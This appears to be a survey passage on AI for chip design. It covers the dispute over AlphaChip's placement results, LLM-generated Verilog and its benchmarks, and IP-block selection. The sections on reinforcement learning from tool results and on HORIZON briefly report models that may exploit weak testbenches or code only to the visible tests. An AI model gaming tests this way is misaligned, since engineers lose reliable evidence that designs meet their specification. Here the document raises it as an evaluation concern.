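Suppose the policy gives three squares probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the mask rules out the first. The other two then have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The program picks one of them, receives a reward of 0 and goes on to the next macro.

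The only reward that isn't 0 comes after the last macro. A simpler program first treats the connections as springs and lets them pull clusters of logic cells into position. The reward is then

R = −(W + λC + γD)

W is the estimated wire length, C is the congestion and D is the density. The paper sets both λ and γ to 0.01. The estimate for one wire is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle of grid squares that contains everything the wire connects. If a wire joins a macro at column 2, row 3, a pin at column 6, row 7, and a new macro at column 4, row 5, its estimated length is 5 + 5 = 10. Moving the new macro to column 10 would increase the estimate to 9 + 5 = 14.

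For a finished layout with scaled values W = 0.10, C = 0.90 and D = 0.50, the reward is −(0.10 + 0.009 + 0.005) = −0.114. A third network predicts the reward in advance. If it predicted −0.13, the layout scored better than predicted, and training makes all the choices that led to it slightly more likely. The reward doesn't show which of the several hundred choices helped, so the program needs many attempts. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists this low sample efficiency as a weakness of AlphaChip.

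The weights can change which layout scores higher. A second layout with W = 0.09, C = 1.40 and D = 0.90 scores −0.113, slightly better than the first. With both weights at 0.5, as in later tests of Google's released code, the first layout scores −0.80 and the second −1.24.

This score is only a proxy for the power, speed and area that a full design flow would report. Training uses it because EDA tools are too slow to evaluate the tens of thousands of examples needed. The score includes no timing analysis.

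AlphaChip can train on other blocks before it works on a new one, which the researchers call pre-training. They pre-trained it on 20 blocks of Google's TPU chips for 48 hours. It could then place the macros of a new block in under a second, or improve the layout by training on that block for up to six more hours. On Ariane, an open-source processor, the pre-trained version settled on a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than one trained from scratch.

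### The results in *Nature*

The researchers tested AlphaChip on five TPU blocks that were not used in its pre-training. They compared its layouts with the manual ones from the previous TPU and with those from RePlAce, an academic program that spreads components apart as if they were electric charges. A commercial tool placed the logic cells and measured the results.

| Block | Worst timing miss (ps): RePlAce / manual / AlphaChip | Wire length (m): RePlAce / manual / AlphaChip |
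|---|---|---|
| 1 | 374 / 136 / 84 | 52.1 / 51.1 / 51.3 |
| 2 | 97 / 75 / 59 | 61.1 / 62.9 / 59.1 |
| 3 | 193 / 18 / 11 | 18.8 / 20.7 / 20.8 |
| 4 | 58 / 58 / 52 | 27.4 / 29.2 / 28.5 |
| 5 | 156 / 107 / 68 | 31.8 / 38.0 / 36.6 |

AlphaChip had the smallest worst-case timing miss on every block. It used less power than the manual layout on three blocks but more on two, and its total timing miss was larger than the manual layout's on three. RePlAce had the shortest wires on three blocks, but Mirhoseini and colleagues judged its layouts for the first three blocks unusable because of timing or congestion.

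The table gives one result per method and block. AlphaChip's worst timing miss was 6 to 52 picoseconds smaller than the manual placement's, but Jeong and Kahng had seen slack change by 123 picoseconds after a 1-picosecond change in settings, so the difference on any one block could be noise. If the two methods were equally good, however, AlphaChip would have only a 1 in 32 chance of doing better on all five blocks.

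The researchers also ran 80 simulated annealing experiments on each block, for 18 hours each. The best annealing layouts had 14.4 per cent more wire and 24.1 per cent more congestion on average than the learned layouts. This comparison used only the proxy measures, so it doesn't show how the annealing layouts would have performed as finished circuits.

### The San Diego tests

Google released code for the method in January 2022. In 2023, a group at the University of California, San Diego, including Kahng, published a test of it. The group rewrote the study after Google's researchers objected, and a journal accepted the new version in December 2025. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), a preprint that now contains the new version, describes both rounds of the study. Cheng and Kahng helped create RePlAce, so they had a stake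 in the outcome.

The 2023 test used 17 old IBM circuits and three open-source designs: Ariane, BlackParrot and MemPool. Simulated annealing and human designers did better than Google's code. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, reply that the group had tested a much weaker version of their method, and that even this version beat RePlAce. The updated test changed most of the conditions they objected to:

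| | *Nature* paper | 2023 test | Updated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released pre-trained model |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Processes collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Length of training | Until progress stopped | Google's suggested 200 rounds | Up to 400 rounds, with repeats after failures |
| Manufacturing process | 7 nm or smaller | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

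Goldie and colleagues compare leaving out pre-training to testing AlphaGo, Google's Go program, before it had trained on any games. The San Diego group answers that Google's code came without pre-training scripts, and that Google had reported in its own notes equal or better results on Ariane without pre-training. In the updated test, pre-training shortened the wires on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot from 47.8 to 33.2 metres. It also let AlphaChip finish an enlarged Ariane with 532 macros, on which training from scratch failed. But on the same BlackParrot, simulated annealing needed only 28.9 metres of wire, and Cadence's commercial placer needed 23.1.

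On compute, Cheng and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Google researchers that recommends eight GPUs and reports that adding data-collection processes speeds up training without improving the result. The objection about convergence is harder to settle because training is unstable. Of two runs with the same design, machine and random seed, one could produce a good layout and the other none.

Goldie and colleagues also argue that older processes are a poor test. Below 10 nanometres, routing becomes congested at lower densities, so the reward may need different weights for older designs. The updated test therefore includes an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. Its results after routing were:

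| Method | Ariane: wires (m) / total timing misses (ns) | BlackParrot: wires / misses | MemPool: wires / misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 1.01 / 105 | 8.88 / 1,449 | 27.2 / 629 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.89 / 141 | 7.27 / 425 | 26.9 / 941 |
| RePlAce | 0.92 / 124 | 6.72 / 590 | 26.2 / 820 |
| Cadence's placer | 0.84 / 146 | 6.10 / 240 | 23.3 / 225 |
| Human designers | 1.18 / 82 | 6.52 / 357 | 24.6 / 193 |

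Cadence's placer had the shortest wires on all three designs, and AlphaChip beat simulated annealing on timing on two of them. Across all nine combinations of design and process, annealing had a clear advantage over AlphaChip in wire length but not in timing. Annealing had shorter wires in seven combinations, while AlphaChip had smaller total timing misses in five (according to the paper's table, though the text gives six).

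The difference in computing time was much larger. On the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, AlphaChip used about 21,500 CPU-hours, counting one GPU as ten CPUs. Simulated annealing used about 900, and Cadence's placer used fewer than three.

The group also repeated some runs. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, nine AlphaChip runs without pre-training averaged 1.008 metres of wire, with a standard deviation of 0.015. Ten annealing runs averaged 0.898, with a standard deviation of 0.005, so noise can't explain the gap. Average timing misses were 160 nanoseconds for AlphaChip and 94 for annealing, but the timing evidence is weaker because the AlphaChip runs varied by 88 nanoseconds. The group did not repeat its runs of the pre-trained version.

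Google's repository includes one 7-nanometre design, a version of Ariane. When the San Diego group ran AlphaChip on it, the proxy cost was 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 Google published, which suggests that the group ran the program correctly. Annealing did better than both, at 0.750. The public files lack the timing data needed for a full comparison.

The two sides also disagreed about whether AlphaChip benefited from initial positions for the logic cells. In 2023, the group found that AlphaChip's wires were up to 10 per cent shorter when a commercial tool had already suggested these positions. Goldie and colleagues removed this information in a test on a TPU block and saw no loss of quality. The updated study also found no benefit from it, so Google's researchers appear to have been right on this point.

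The other question was whether a better proxy cost means a better chip. The group took 30 good AlphaChip layouts of the 7-nanometre Ariane and compared their ranking by proxy cost with their rankings after routing. The rankings agreed on about 70 per cent of pairs for wire length, but on only about 53 per cent for the worst timing miss, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Goldie and colleagues had criticised the 2023 version of this test for leaving out poor layouts, which can make a correlation look weaker. They also note that the 2023 test found a weak positive correlation for most measures. But a search that has found good layouts must still choose among them, and the proxy cost gives little guidance on which will meet timing.

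A newer version of the method might do better. In *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Jiang, Songhori and colleagues from Google and the University of Texas at Austin replaced the spring-based step with DREAMPlace, another placement program, a change Google now recommends. Cheng and colleagues left this version out of their main comparison because they wanted to test the claims in *Nature*.

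### Markov's criticism and the internal Google study

Igor Markov's *The False Dawn* (2023) argued that Google's method lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. Markov ran no new experiments and relied on two existing evaluations, the San Diego test and an unpublished paper from a second group at Google.

Igor Markov's 2024 article, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, explains why AlphaChip might perform poorly. AlphaChip can't move a macro after placing the next one, whereas simulated annealing keeps rearranging all of them. Its coarse grid also pushes small macros apart. On one IBM circuit, AlphaChip's layout had 60 per cent more wire than RePlAce's.

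Markov also objects that the advertised six hours leave out pre-training. According to the *Nature* paper, training on one new block took up to 1,920 CPU-hours, and annealing took 2,880. Pre-training on 20 workers for 48 hours would add 19,200 CPU-hours. Divided among the five test blocks, that brings AlphaChip's total to 5,760 CPU-hours per block, twice as many as annealing. The two methods are equal if the pre-training is divided among 20 blocks, and AlphaChip uses less compute if a company reuses the same pre-trained model on more blocks than that.

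He is wrong, however, to say that the *Nature* paper didn't study the effect of the simulated annealing that Google applied to AlphaChip's layouts before manufacture. The paper reports that this step shortened the wires by an average of 1.07 per cent and barely changed congestion.

*Stronger Baselines*, an internal Google paper from 2022, ran its tests on 20 TPU blocks and the 17 IBM circuits, and gave simulated annealing more kinds of move and better starting layouts. It concluded that annealing, properly implemented, outperformed the method in *Nature*. Google refused to publish the paper. Goldie and colleagues say an internal review committee found that the experiments didn't support the conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the stronger annealing. Outsiders can't check either side's results on the TPU blocks.

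Goldie and colleagues add that Markov's employer, Synopsys, sells competing software, and that he helped write the internal paper without disclosing this in his own articles. If he did help write it, one of the two evaluations he relied on was partly his own.

The dispute also led to allegations of misconduct. A researcher whom Google fired in 2022 sued the company, alleging fraud. Mirhoseini and Goldie deny the allegation and cite a sworn statement that he had told a Google investigator he had no evidence. *Nature* began an investigation in 2023 and attached a warning to the paper. In September 2024, it removed the warning and published an addendum by the research team. Goldie and colleagues quote a *Nature* editor as writing that "there is little that actually needs correcting".

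With the addendum, Google released the pre-trained model that the San Diego group later used. In a 2024 article, Markov objected that the addendum's new results cover only one more secret TPU block, and that Google didn't say which circuits it had used to train the model. Those circuits could have included some of the test circuits, but he offers no evidence that they did.

### Use in Google's chips

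Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the method's layouts "superhuman" and says that they are in hardware around the world. Goldie and colleagues give a list:

| Date | Chip | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | TPU v5e | 10 |
| September 2021 | TPU v5p | 15 |
| October 2022 | Trillium (TPU) | 25 |
| March 2024 | Axion (general-purpose processor) | 7 |

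Goldie and colleagues add that the chip designer MediaTek extended the method for its own products. Markov suggested that Google might have used inferior layouts to support its research. They call this absurd because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project. They say the TPU team took a long time to trust AlphaChip's layouts, even after it was beating human experts on the measurements.

The growing numbers suggest that Google's chip designers found the method useful, but they don't measure how much of the benefit came from reinforcement learning. For the first TPU that used AlphaChip's layouts, annealing refined those layouts, a commercial tool placed the logic cells, and an outside company finished the routing and clock network.

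The best evidence that AlphaChip beat the alternatives on Google's own designs is a blind study from May 2020, also described by Goldie and colleagues. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked layouts without knowing which method produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If the methods were equally good, AlphaChip would do at least this well about 2 per cent of the time against the first placer and less than once in 3,000 times against the second. AlphaChip also produced the best layout more often than human experts did.

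Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Outsiders still can't check how well Google set up the commercial tools, because the blocks are secret and the licences forbid Google to publish the comparison. Later improvements to those tools don't seem to explain the different result in San Diego. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, the 2019 and 2020 versions of Cadence's placer also produced shorter wires than AlphaChip, though with worse timing. AlphaChip may suit TPU blocks better because it was trained on them.

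### What a fair comparison needs

Cheng and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no published study in which outsiders had reproduced the *Nature* results. Google's researchers say that another team at the company reproduced them before Google released the code. A complete outside reproduction would need the TPU blocks used for training and testing, which Google has not released.

Researchers need public designs to test the method fairly on other circuits, but these are scarce, and Goldie and colleagues know of none for the most advanced processes. Goldie and colleagues also say they asked the San Diego group more than ten times for the netlists from the 2023 test without receiving them. The group has since published its data and scripts, but it admits that it can't regenerate some of its files because a program in the flow gives different results each time. To test a pre-trained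 method, researchers also need a list of its training circuits so they can exclude those circuits from the test.

A new method must be compared with the best versions of other methods that their developers can make, because it can easily look impressive against older versions of them. Between its two studies, the San Diego group changed its annealing program to periodically copy the best layouts and discard the worst. The new version used a quarter of the processors and improved the proxy cost by up to 26 per cent.

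Each method should also have the same computing budget. The 21,500 CPU-hours that AlphaChip used on BlackParrot would be enough for 24 annealing runs, or for thousands of runs of Cadence's placer with slightly different floorplans. Engineers could keep the best result, as they do with other noisy tools. The budget should include AlphaChip's pre-training, divided by the number of blocks that use it.

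Researchers should run every method several times and report the average and spread, including runs that fail to produce a layout. They should compare power, timing and area after routing, and report proxy costs separately. On the 7-nanometre MemPool, for example, the human layout had a much worse proxy cost than AlphaChip's (1.61 against 1.06) but shorter wires and less than a third of the timing misses.

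Google could run such a test on its TPU blocks and let independent engineers inspect the results without publishing the designs. Until it does, the public evidence favours simulated annealing and commercial placers on wire length and cost, and the claim that AlphaChip is better for TPUs depends on Google's own account.

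## Language models that write hardware code, from 2023

A language model that writes RTL from a prose specification determines what the circuit computes, usually with no earlier version to check the result against. Its errors can therefore change the circuit's function, whereas a circuit with a macro placed badly by AlphaChip still computes what its netlist describes.

### A signal that arrives one cycle early

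Suppose the specification reads: "Pass the input d through two registers in a row, q1 and q2, and output q2." A model might write

```verilog
module delay2 (input clk, input d, output reg q2);
  reg q1;
  always @(posedge clk) begin
    q1 = d;
    q2 = q1;
  end
endmodule
```

The two lines between `begin` and `end` run at every clock tick. The `=` sign is a blocking assignment, which takes effect before the next line runs. The correct code uses the non-blocking `<=`, which works out both right-hand sides first and then updates both registers together. If d is 1 at the first tick and 0 at the second, the registers change as follows:

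| | q1, q2 with `=` | q1, q2 with `<=` |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first tick | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| After the first tick (d = 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| After the second tick (d = 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

With `=`, the 1 reaches the output a cycle early. The code compiles, and synthesis builds the faulty circuit. A testbench that compares q2 with the expected value at every tick catches the error, but one that holds d at 1 for ten ticks before checking q2 misses it.

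Youngman and colleagues warn that mistakes with these assignments can also pass simulation and then fail in the chip. This can happen if the two lines are in separate `always` blocks, because Verilog lets the simulator run such blocks in either order. The simulation might then show a one-cycle delay, while synthesis builds two registers in series.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest method is prompting, in which an engineer gives a general-purpose model the specification and the first line of the module and asks for the rest. The model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Most programming languages use `=` for assignment, and Youngman and colleagues estimate that hardware code makes up less than 0.1 per cent of public code, so a general model may well wrongly favour `=` after `q1`. In *LLM4RTL* (2026), five small open models with about seven billion parameters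 each solved between 10 and 36 per cent of simple Verilog tasks at the first attempt.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on hardware code, which makes the model more likely to write typical Verilog. *Agentic Hardware Design as Repository-Level Code Evolution* (Yu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) lists the main early examples. VeriGen trained open models on a large collection of hardware code. NVIDIA's ChipNeMo adapted models to several chip-design tasks, including writing tool scripts and summarising bugs. RTLCoder came with a public dataset and a small model that wrote better RTL than GPT-3.5. Later projects such as CraftRTL generated artificial training examples with methods that guaranteed the code was correct.

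Small models can fail at writing hardware code for reasons other than a lack of hardware knowledge. In *Kolpona*, Farazi, Uddin and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters that solved 31.7 per cent of the tasks in VerilogEval, a common test. Nearly half of its answers reached the length limit, mostly because the model was still reasoning. The researchers rewrote the weights of 16 neurons to suppress this and other faults, such as using the digits 2 to 9 in binary numbers, and the score rose to 55.4 per cent. They made some of the changes after looking at VerilogEval failures, but the score also doubled, from 19 to 38 per cent, on RTLLM, a test they hadn't used to guide the changes. Tasks involving state machines, circuits that step through a sequence of states, improved least because most of the mistakes there were in the logic.

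### Repair from tool messages

AutoChip compiles and simulates the model's code, then returns the error messages to the model for another attempt. If the model had left out the word `reg` before q2, the compiler would reject the assignment and report its line number, and the model could add the word. RTLFixer specialises in such syntax errors and looks up relevant guidance for the model. Zang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Dawn of Agentic EDA*, describe compiler messages as a fast inner loop and simulation as a slower outer one. The compiler accepts the faulty `=`, but a simulator with a good testbench would report that q2 is 1 after the first tick when it should be 0.

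In a long design, a message like this doesn't show where the fault is. VerilogCoder, from NVIDIA, converts the code into a tree of its parts and follows the failing signal backwards. In the example, it traces q2 back to q1, and q1 back to d. It then gives the model the values of these signals around the failure, which show q1 and q2 changing at the same tick. Youngman and colleagues report that this tracing raised the pass rate by more than 25 percentage points.

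Research on such agents has grown quickly. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Electronic Design Automation*, found one system from 2023, 25 from 2024 and 46 from 2025. But giving a model tools doesn't always help. Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026), in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*, gave several models a compiler, a simulator and a set of files to edit. Kimi K2.5 solved 34 per cent of the problems when it received everything in one prompt, but 22 per cent when it had to use the tools, and 39 per cent of its runs crashed. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 47 to 42 per cent. It recovered to 48 per cent when the instructions required it to read every file, plan its changes, edit and check the result before finishing.

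Gemini ran a simulation in 27 per cent of its successful attempts and 8 per cent of its failed ones. Simulation may have helped, or the easier problems may have been easier to simulate. Another model, GLM-4.7, ran the compiler about six times per attempt and almost always simulated its design, yet solved only 28 per cent of the problems. Yubeaton and colleagues conclude that the model didn't make good use of the messages it received.

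### Reinforcement learning from tool results

Compilers and simulators can also supply the reward for training. The training program samples several answers to one specification from the model, scores them, and makes the choices in the better answers more probable. Suppose an answer scores 0.2 if it compiles, 1 if it also passes the tests, and up to 0.3 more if the synthesised circuit is small. Four answers might score 0, 0.2, 1 and 1.2. Their average is 0.6, so training makes answers like the last two more likely and those like the first two less likely.

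ChipSeek-R1 uses rewards for compilation, correct function, synthesis results, and power, performance and area (PPA). Youngman and colleagues object that systems trained this way learn from a fixed set of reference designs and tests, so what they learn may not carry over to other work. A small example from Wizwand's *Verilog generation on CVDP cid03*, a table of published results on a harder test, fits this objection. The version of CodeV-R1 trained only to imitate another model's answers scored 26.2 per cent, and the version with reinforcement learning scored 26.8. A model can also learn to exploit a weak testbench, since the reward depends on passing the tests and not on meeting the specification.

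### What pass@k measures

Because a model can give a different answer each time, researchers ask for several and report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. If c of n answers to a problem pass its tests, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the probability of choosing k answers that all fail. If 3 of 10 answers pass, pass@1 is 0.3. For k = 5, there are 252 possible choices, of which 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The researchers then average pass@k over all the problems.

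Pass@5 favours models whose answers vary. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem in 5 out of 10 attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 50 per cent, but the first model's pass@5 is also 50 per cent, while the second's is 99.6 per cent. The second model is more useful, but only to an engineer who can tell which answers are right.

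Farazi and colleagues measured how much of this benefit a system can obtain without seeing the official tests. Their system, Kolpona, runs ten agents on each task. It simulates the ten designs with the same inputs, groups those that behave alike and starts from the largest group. It then uses longer simulations and the model's judgement to choose one design. On 78 harder tasks, at least one agent produced a passing design for 56, but Kolpona delivered a passing design for only 46. The largest group is wrong when most agents misread the specification in the same way.

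Pass@k usually doesn't measure a circuit's size or speed. It also depends on the quality of the tests, and some designs that pass them fail equivalence checking. ChipVerilog, one of the benchmarks in *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026), therefore requires a design to pass both the tests and equivalence checking. A benchmark can include equivalence checking because its creators already have a correct design to compare against.

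### VerilogEval and RTLLM

VerilogEval and RTLLM were the standard tests from 2023 onwards. VerilogEval has 156 small tasks from HDLBits, a website of Verilog exercises, and the latest version of RTLLM has 50 designs. *Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) cites VerilogEval scores of 63 per cent for GPT-4o, the best single-answer result in an earlier study, and 94 per cent for an agent.

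By 2026, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that runs on a single graphics card, had scored 73.1 per cent on VerilogEval and 66.0 per cent on RTLLM with one answer and no tools. As part of the Kolpona system, it scored 94.9 and 92.0 per cent. The researchers developed Kolpona's last stage while looking at VerilogEval results, but they ran RTLLM only once, after finishing the system.

These tests can no longer distinguish between the best systems. Kolpona failed only eight VerilogEval tasks, and the test set is so small that the margin of error puts Kolpona's pass rate anywhere from 90 to 97 per cent.

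### CVDP, a harder test

NVIDIA researchers published Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems (CVDP) in June 2025. About 35 hardware engineers wrote 1,313 problems, and the researchers kept 783 after quality checks. In 617 of them, the model receives everything it needs in one prompt. The other 166 are for agents, which work in a small set of files and can run tools. CVDP covers many more kinds of work than VerilogEval. *ACE-RTL* (2026) calls CVDP's problems several orders of magnitude longer, but that can't be true of the prompts, since those for writing RTL from a specification average only about 1,200 tokens.

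Pinckney and colleagues tested eight model configurations. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had these pass@1 scores on the single-prompt coding problems:

| Task | Problems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete unfinished RTL | 94 | 34 |
| Write RTL from a specification | 78 | 48 |
| Modify existing RTL | 56 | 45 |
| Improve code quality or the resulting circuit | 41 | 44 |
| Write test inputs | 68 | 25 |
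| Write code that checks a design's outputs | 53 | 6 |
| Write assertions | 68 | 19 |
| Find and fix bugs | 36 | 53 |
| All coding tasks | 494 | 34 |

Youngman and colleagues cited this result in 2026 when they wrote that pass rates on production-like tasks did not exceed 34 per cent. The models tested were from the first half of 2025. The average was low largely because of the three kinds of verification task, where models often failed even to write valid code.

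Newer models do better on RTL. In March 2026, Yubeaton and colleagues reported scores of 58.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 49.7 for GPT Codex-5.3. These scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier 34 per cent. Each corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 302, so the researchers probably left out the verification tasks, which need a commercial simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had averaged about 43 per cent on the five remaining kinds of task, so the best score seems to have risen by about 16 points in nine months.

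Progress on the agent problems looks slower. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 41 per cent on these problems, excluding the verification tasks, when given each one as a single prompt. Yubeaton and colleagues' best result was 48 per cent, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with the improved instructions.

Comparisons between studies can also mislead. In May 2026, Wizwand listed scores of 44 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 42.8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 on writing RTL from a specification, both lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score a year earlier. This is more likely due to differences in the tests than to a decline in the models. *GateTruth* (2026), which uses its own set of 60 RTL tasks, illustrates how large such effects can be. At first GPT-5 solved 28 tasks and returned no usable answer on 22. After the researchers raised the length limit and changed the program that extracts the code, it solved 43,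 about the same as Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 42.

Among these results, Kolpona scored highest at writing RTL from a specification without seeing the official tests. It solved 59 per cent of those problems, compared with 37 per cent for its underlying model alone. A later edition of the benchmark may make future comparisons even harder. Si2's *Summary and Key Improvements in CVDP 1.1.0* announces changes in June 2026 aimed at agents.

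### A perfect score with visible tests

Yu and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, report that their agent, HORIZON, scores 100 per cent on VerilogEval, RTLLM and all nine CVDP coding categories. HORIZON uses GPT-5.3 and stores each accepted version of a design in a version-control system. After every attempt, it receives the output of the official tests, including simulator messages and failure traces, and it continues until the design passes. When the task was to complete unfinished RTL, 3 per cent of designs passed after the first round, and it took 82 rounds for all of them to pass.

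Under the CVDP rules, the model normally cannot see the tests. With HORIZON, the same tests were used to guide the repairs and to calculate the score, so a perfect result means that every design eventually passed those tests. If the tests for a circuit always used the same ten inputs, code that only produced the ten expected outputs would pass. Yu and colleagues call this risk "over-solving". They recommend calculating the final score with a second, hidden set of tests, along with random inputs or equivalence checking.

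The results are still informative about verification. HORIZON passed 79 per cent of the assertion tasks after its first round, compared with 19 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single answer. On tasks that required code to check a design's outputs, HORIZON passed only 4 per cent after the first round and needed 19 rounds to pass them all. Writing such code at the first attempt therefore still seemed difficult, although Yu and colleagues caution that the first round doesn't measure what the model could do in a single answer.

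### Scarce code and public tests

Companies still keep most of their RTL secret, and Pinckney and colleagues had to commission new problems partly because there were too few good public designs. General models have improved a great deal despite this shortage. It probably matters most for specialised circuits and company-specific conventions, which a model has had little chance to learn from public code.

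Public tests have a related problem called contamination. If a model's training data included a test problem and its solution, the model may reproduce the answer from memory. This is a particular concern for VerilogEval, whose exercises come from a public website. Farazi and colleagues removed near-copies of VerilogEval tasks from their own practice set, but they couldn't remove them from the underlying model's training data. They acknowledge that performance on private designs may differ. CVDP's engineers wrote their problems from scratch, which protected the first results, but the problems have been public since June 2025, so later models may have been trained on them.

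### Longer designs

Youngman and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which generated code lost coherence beyond about 100 to 150 lines, and one in which models failed completely on designs longer than about 3,500 lines. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long design has many connections between modules that must all be consistent.

Dividing the design into modules before writing code helps. The system in *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (Yin, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) starts from a prose specification and a block diagram. For a circuit that classifies images, it first lists the modules and the signals that connect them. It then describes each module's operations, including which inputs start an operation and how many clock cycles the data takes to arrive. Agents write and test each module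 separately before connecting them. If a test fails, one agent chooses internal signals to record, another diagnoses the fault and a third edits the code.

The researchers tried this on seven hardware designs, including a processor, with an average of 780 lines of RTL each. All seven passed. Of two earlier systems, one produced no passing designs and the other produced one. The same team chose the designs and wrote the final tests, so other researchers still need to confirm the result. Still, the 150-line limit seems to be a limit of older methods. It isn't clear how far dividing the work can go, especially when the original specification is incomplete. The system derives both the code and its own tests from the same description of each module, so a mistake in that description could go unnoticed until someone runs an independent test.

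### Area compared with human designs

Generated circuits that work can still be too large. Youngman and colleagues cite areas 1.11 to 1.38 times those of human-optimised designs. These figures come from the original RTLLM paper, first released in 2023, so they describe much older models.

More recent claims point the other way. Youngman and colleagues also cite a 2026 talk in which Anirudh Devgan, the head of Cadence, described a case where AI produced more than 500 lines of RTL in an hour instead of a week, with 28 per cent less area. But Cadence sells such tools, and a single case is weak evidence about typical designs. RTLScout reduced a multiplier's area by 34 per cent, which shows that a language model can save area when it receives synthesis reports and has time to search, but it started from a simple circuit rather than an expert's best work. The pass rates above for writing RTL from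 a specification measure only whether the circuit works, so a model can score well with a design that a chip company would reject as too large or too slow.

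## Selecting and connecting IP blocks

An engineer who needs a memory controller can license one as an IP block instead of writing its RTL or having a language model write it. Licensing IP blocks became common in the 1990s. The Virtual Socket Interface Alliance, whose members included Synopsys, Cadence and the processor designer ARM, worked from 1996 to 2008 on standards for exchanging and combining blocks. It also developed a way to measure a block's quality that covered how the supplier designed and supported it.

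The engineer first looks for blocks with the right function, then checks whether they suit the manufacturing process. Some suppliers deliver RTL, which the buyer can synthesise for any process, but the buyer then has to estimate the PPA. Others deliver a finished layout, which has a known size and speed but works only in the process it was drawn for. The engineer also checks how thoroughly the supplier tested the block, whether working chips already contain it, what the licence costs and allows, and who will help if the block fails.

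Engineers who choose finished components for circuit boards face similar questions. In *DS2Agent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add questions about operating temperature, supply voltage and whether the part is in stock. They note that some problems appear only when engineers write the software that controls the part (its driver) or test the assembled system.

### What IP-XACT describes

A supplier usually delivers a block as a large collection of files, such as RTL, simulation models, synthesis constraints and manuals. IP-XACT is a standard format for describing that collection so that software can read it. According to DVCon's *IP XACT Demystified*, the first version appeared in December 2004 and the current one in 2022. Accellera's *IP-XACT User Guide* (2023) calls it an "electronic data book". For each block, it records

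- the ports and the settings that the buyer can change
- the registers and their addresses
- which ports together form a bus interface, and which protocol they use
- where to find each file.

A design tool can use these descriptions to connect blocks. Two bus interfaces may be connected only if they refer to the same protocol definition or to compatible ones. Accellera's example is I2S, a three-wire connection for digital audio, in which one side, the initiator, generates the clock. If an engineer connected two initiators, both would drive the clock wire. A tool could detect this conflict from the descriptions without reading any Verilog.

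The tool can also work out addresses. Suppose two blocks each have 4,096 bytes of registers, and the tool places the first at 0x40000000. The second can start at 0x40001000, since 4,096 is 1000 in hexadecimal. Software will then find a control register 8 bytes from the start of the second block at 0x40001008.

IP-XACT gives much less help with choosing a block. Accellera leaves suppliers free to decide which files to deliver, so a block with no verification report can still have a valid description. IEEE (2023), the engineering body that publishes the standard, lists connections, address maps, registers and files in its summary of the current edition, but not price, licence terms, known bugs or speed in a particular process. Engineers mostly have to look those up in datasheets and contracts. Suppliers can add their own fields, called vendor extensions. Erwin de Kock, who chairs the standard's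 working group, told the journalist John Blyler that physical design planning was still one of these extensions in 2022 because too few people wanted to standardise it.

### Choosing among three memory controllers

The simplest way to automate the choice is to filter a catalogue and score what remains. Suppose a chip needs a memory controller that works in a 22-nanometre process, has a licence that allows commercial sale, and moves at least 6 gigabytes a second in the worst operating conditions. These are hard constraints, so a block that fails one is out, however good it is otherwise. The engineer gives each block a score out of 10 for everything else:

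| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in the 22 nm process | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licence allows sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worst-case speed (GB/s) | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Area score | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| Power score | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Verification score | 5 | 9 | 7 |

C is too slow. With weights of 0.4 for area, 0.4 for power and 0.2 for verification, the others score

A: 0.4 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.8
B: 0.4 × 6 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.2 × 9 = 6.2

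A wins. If the company cares more about avoiding bugs and uses weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, A scores 6.75 and B scores 7.25, so B wins. If area and power have equal weights, B wins whenever the weight on verification is above 3/7, or about 0.43. Calculation can't determine the right weights, because they depend on how much extra silicon the company would accept to reduce the risk of a respin.

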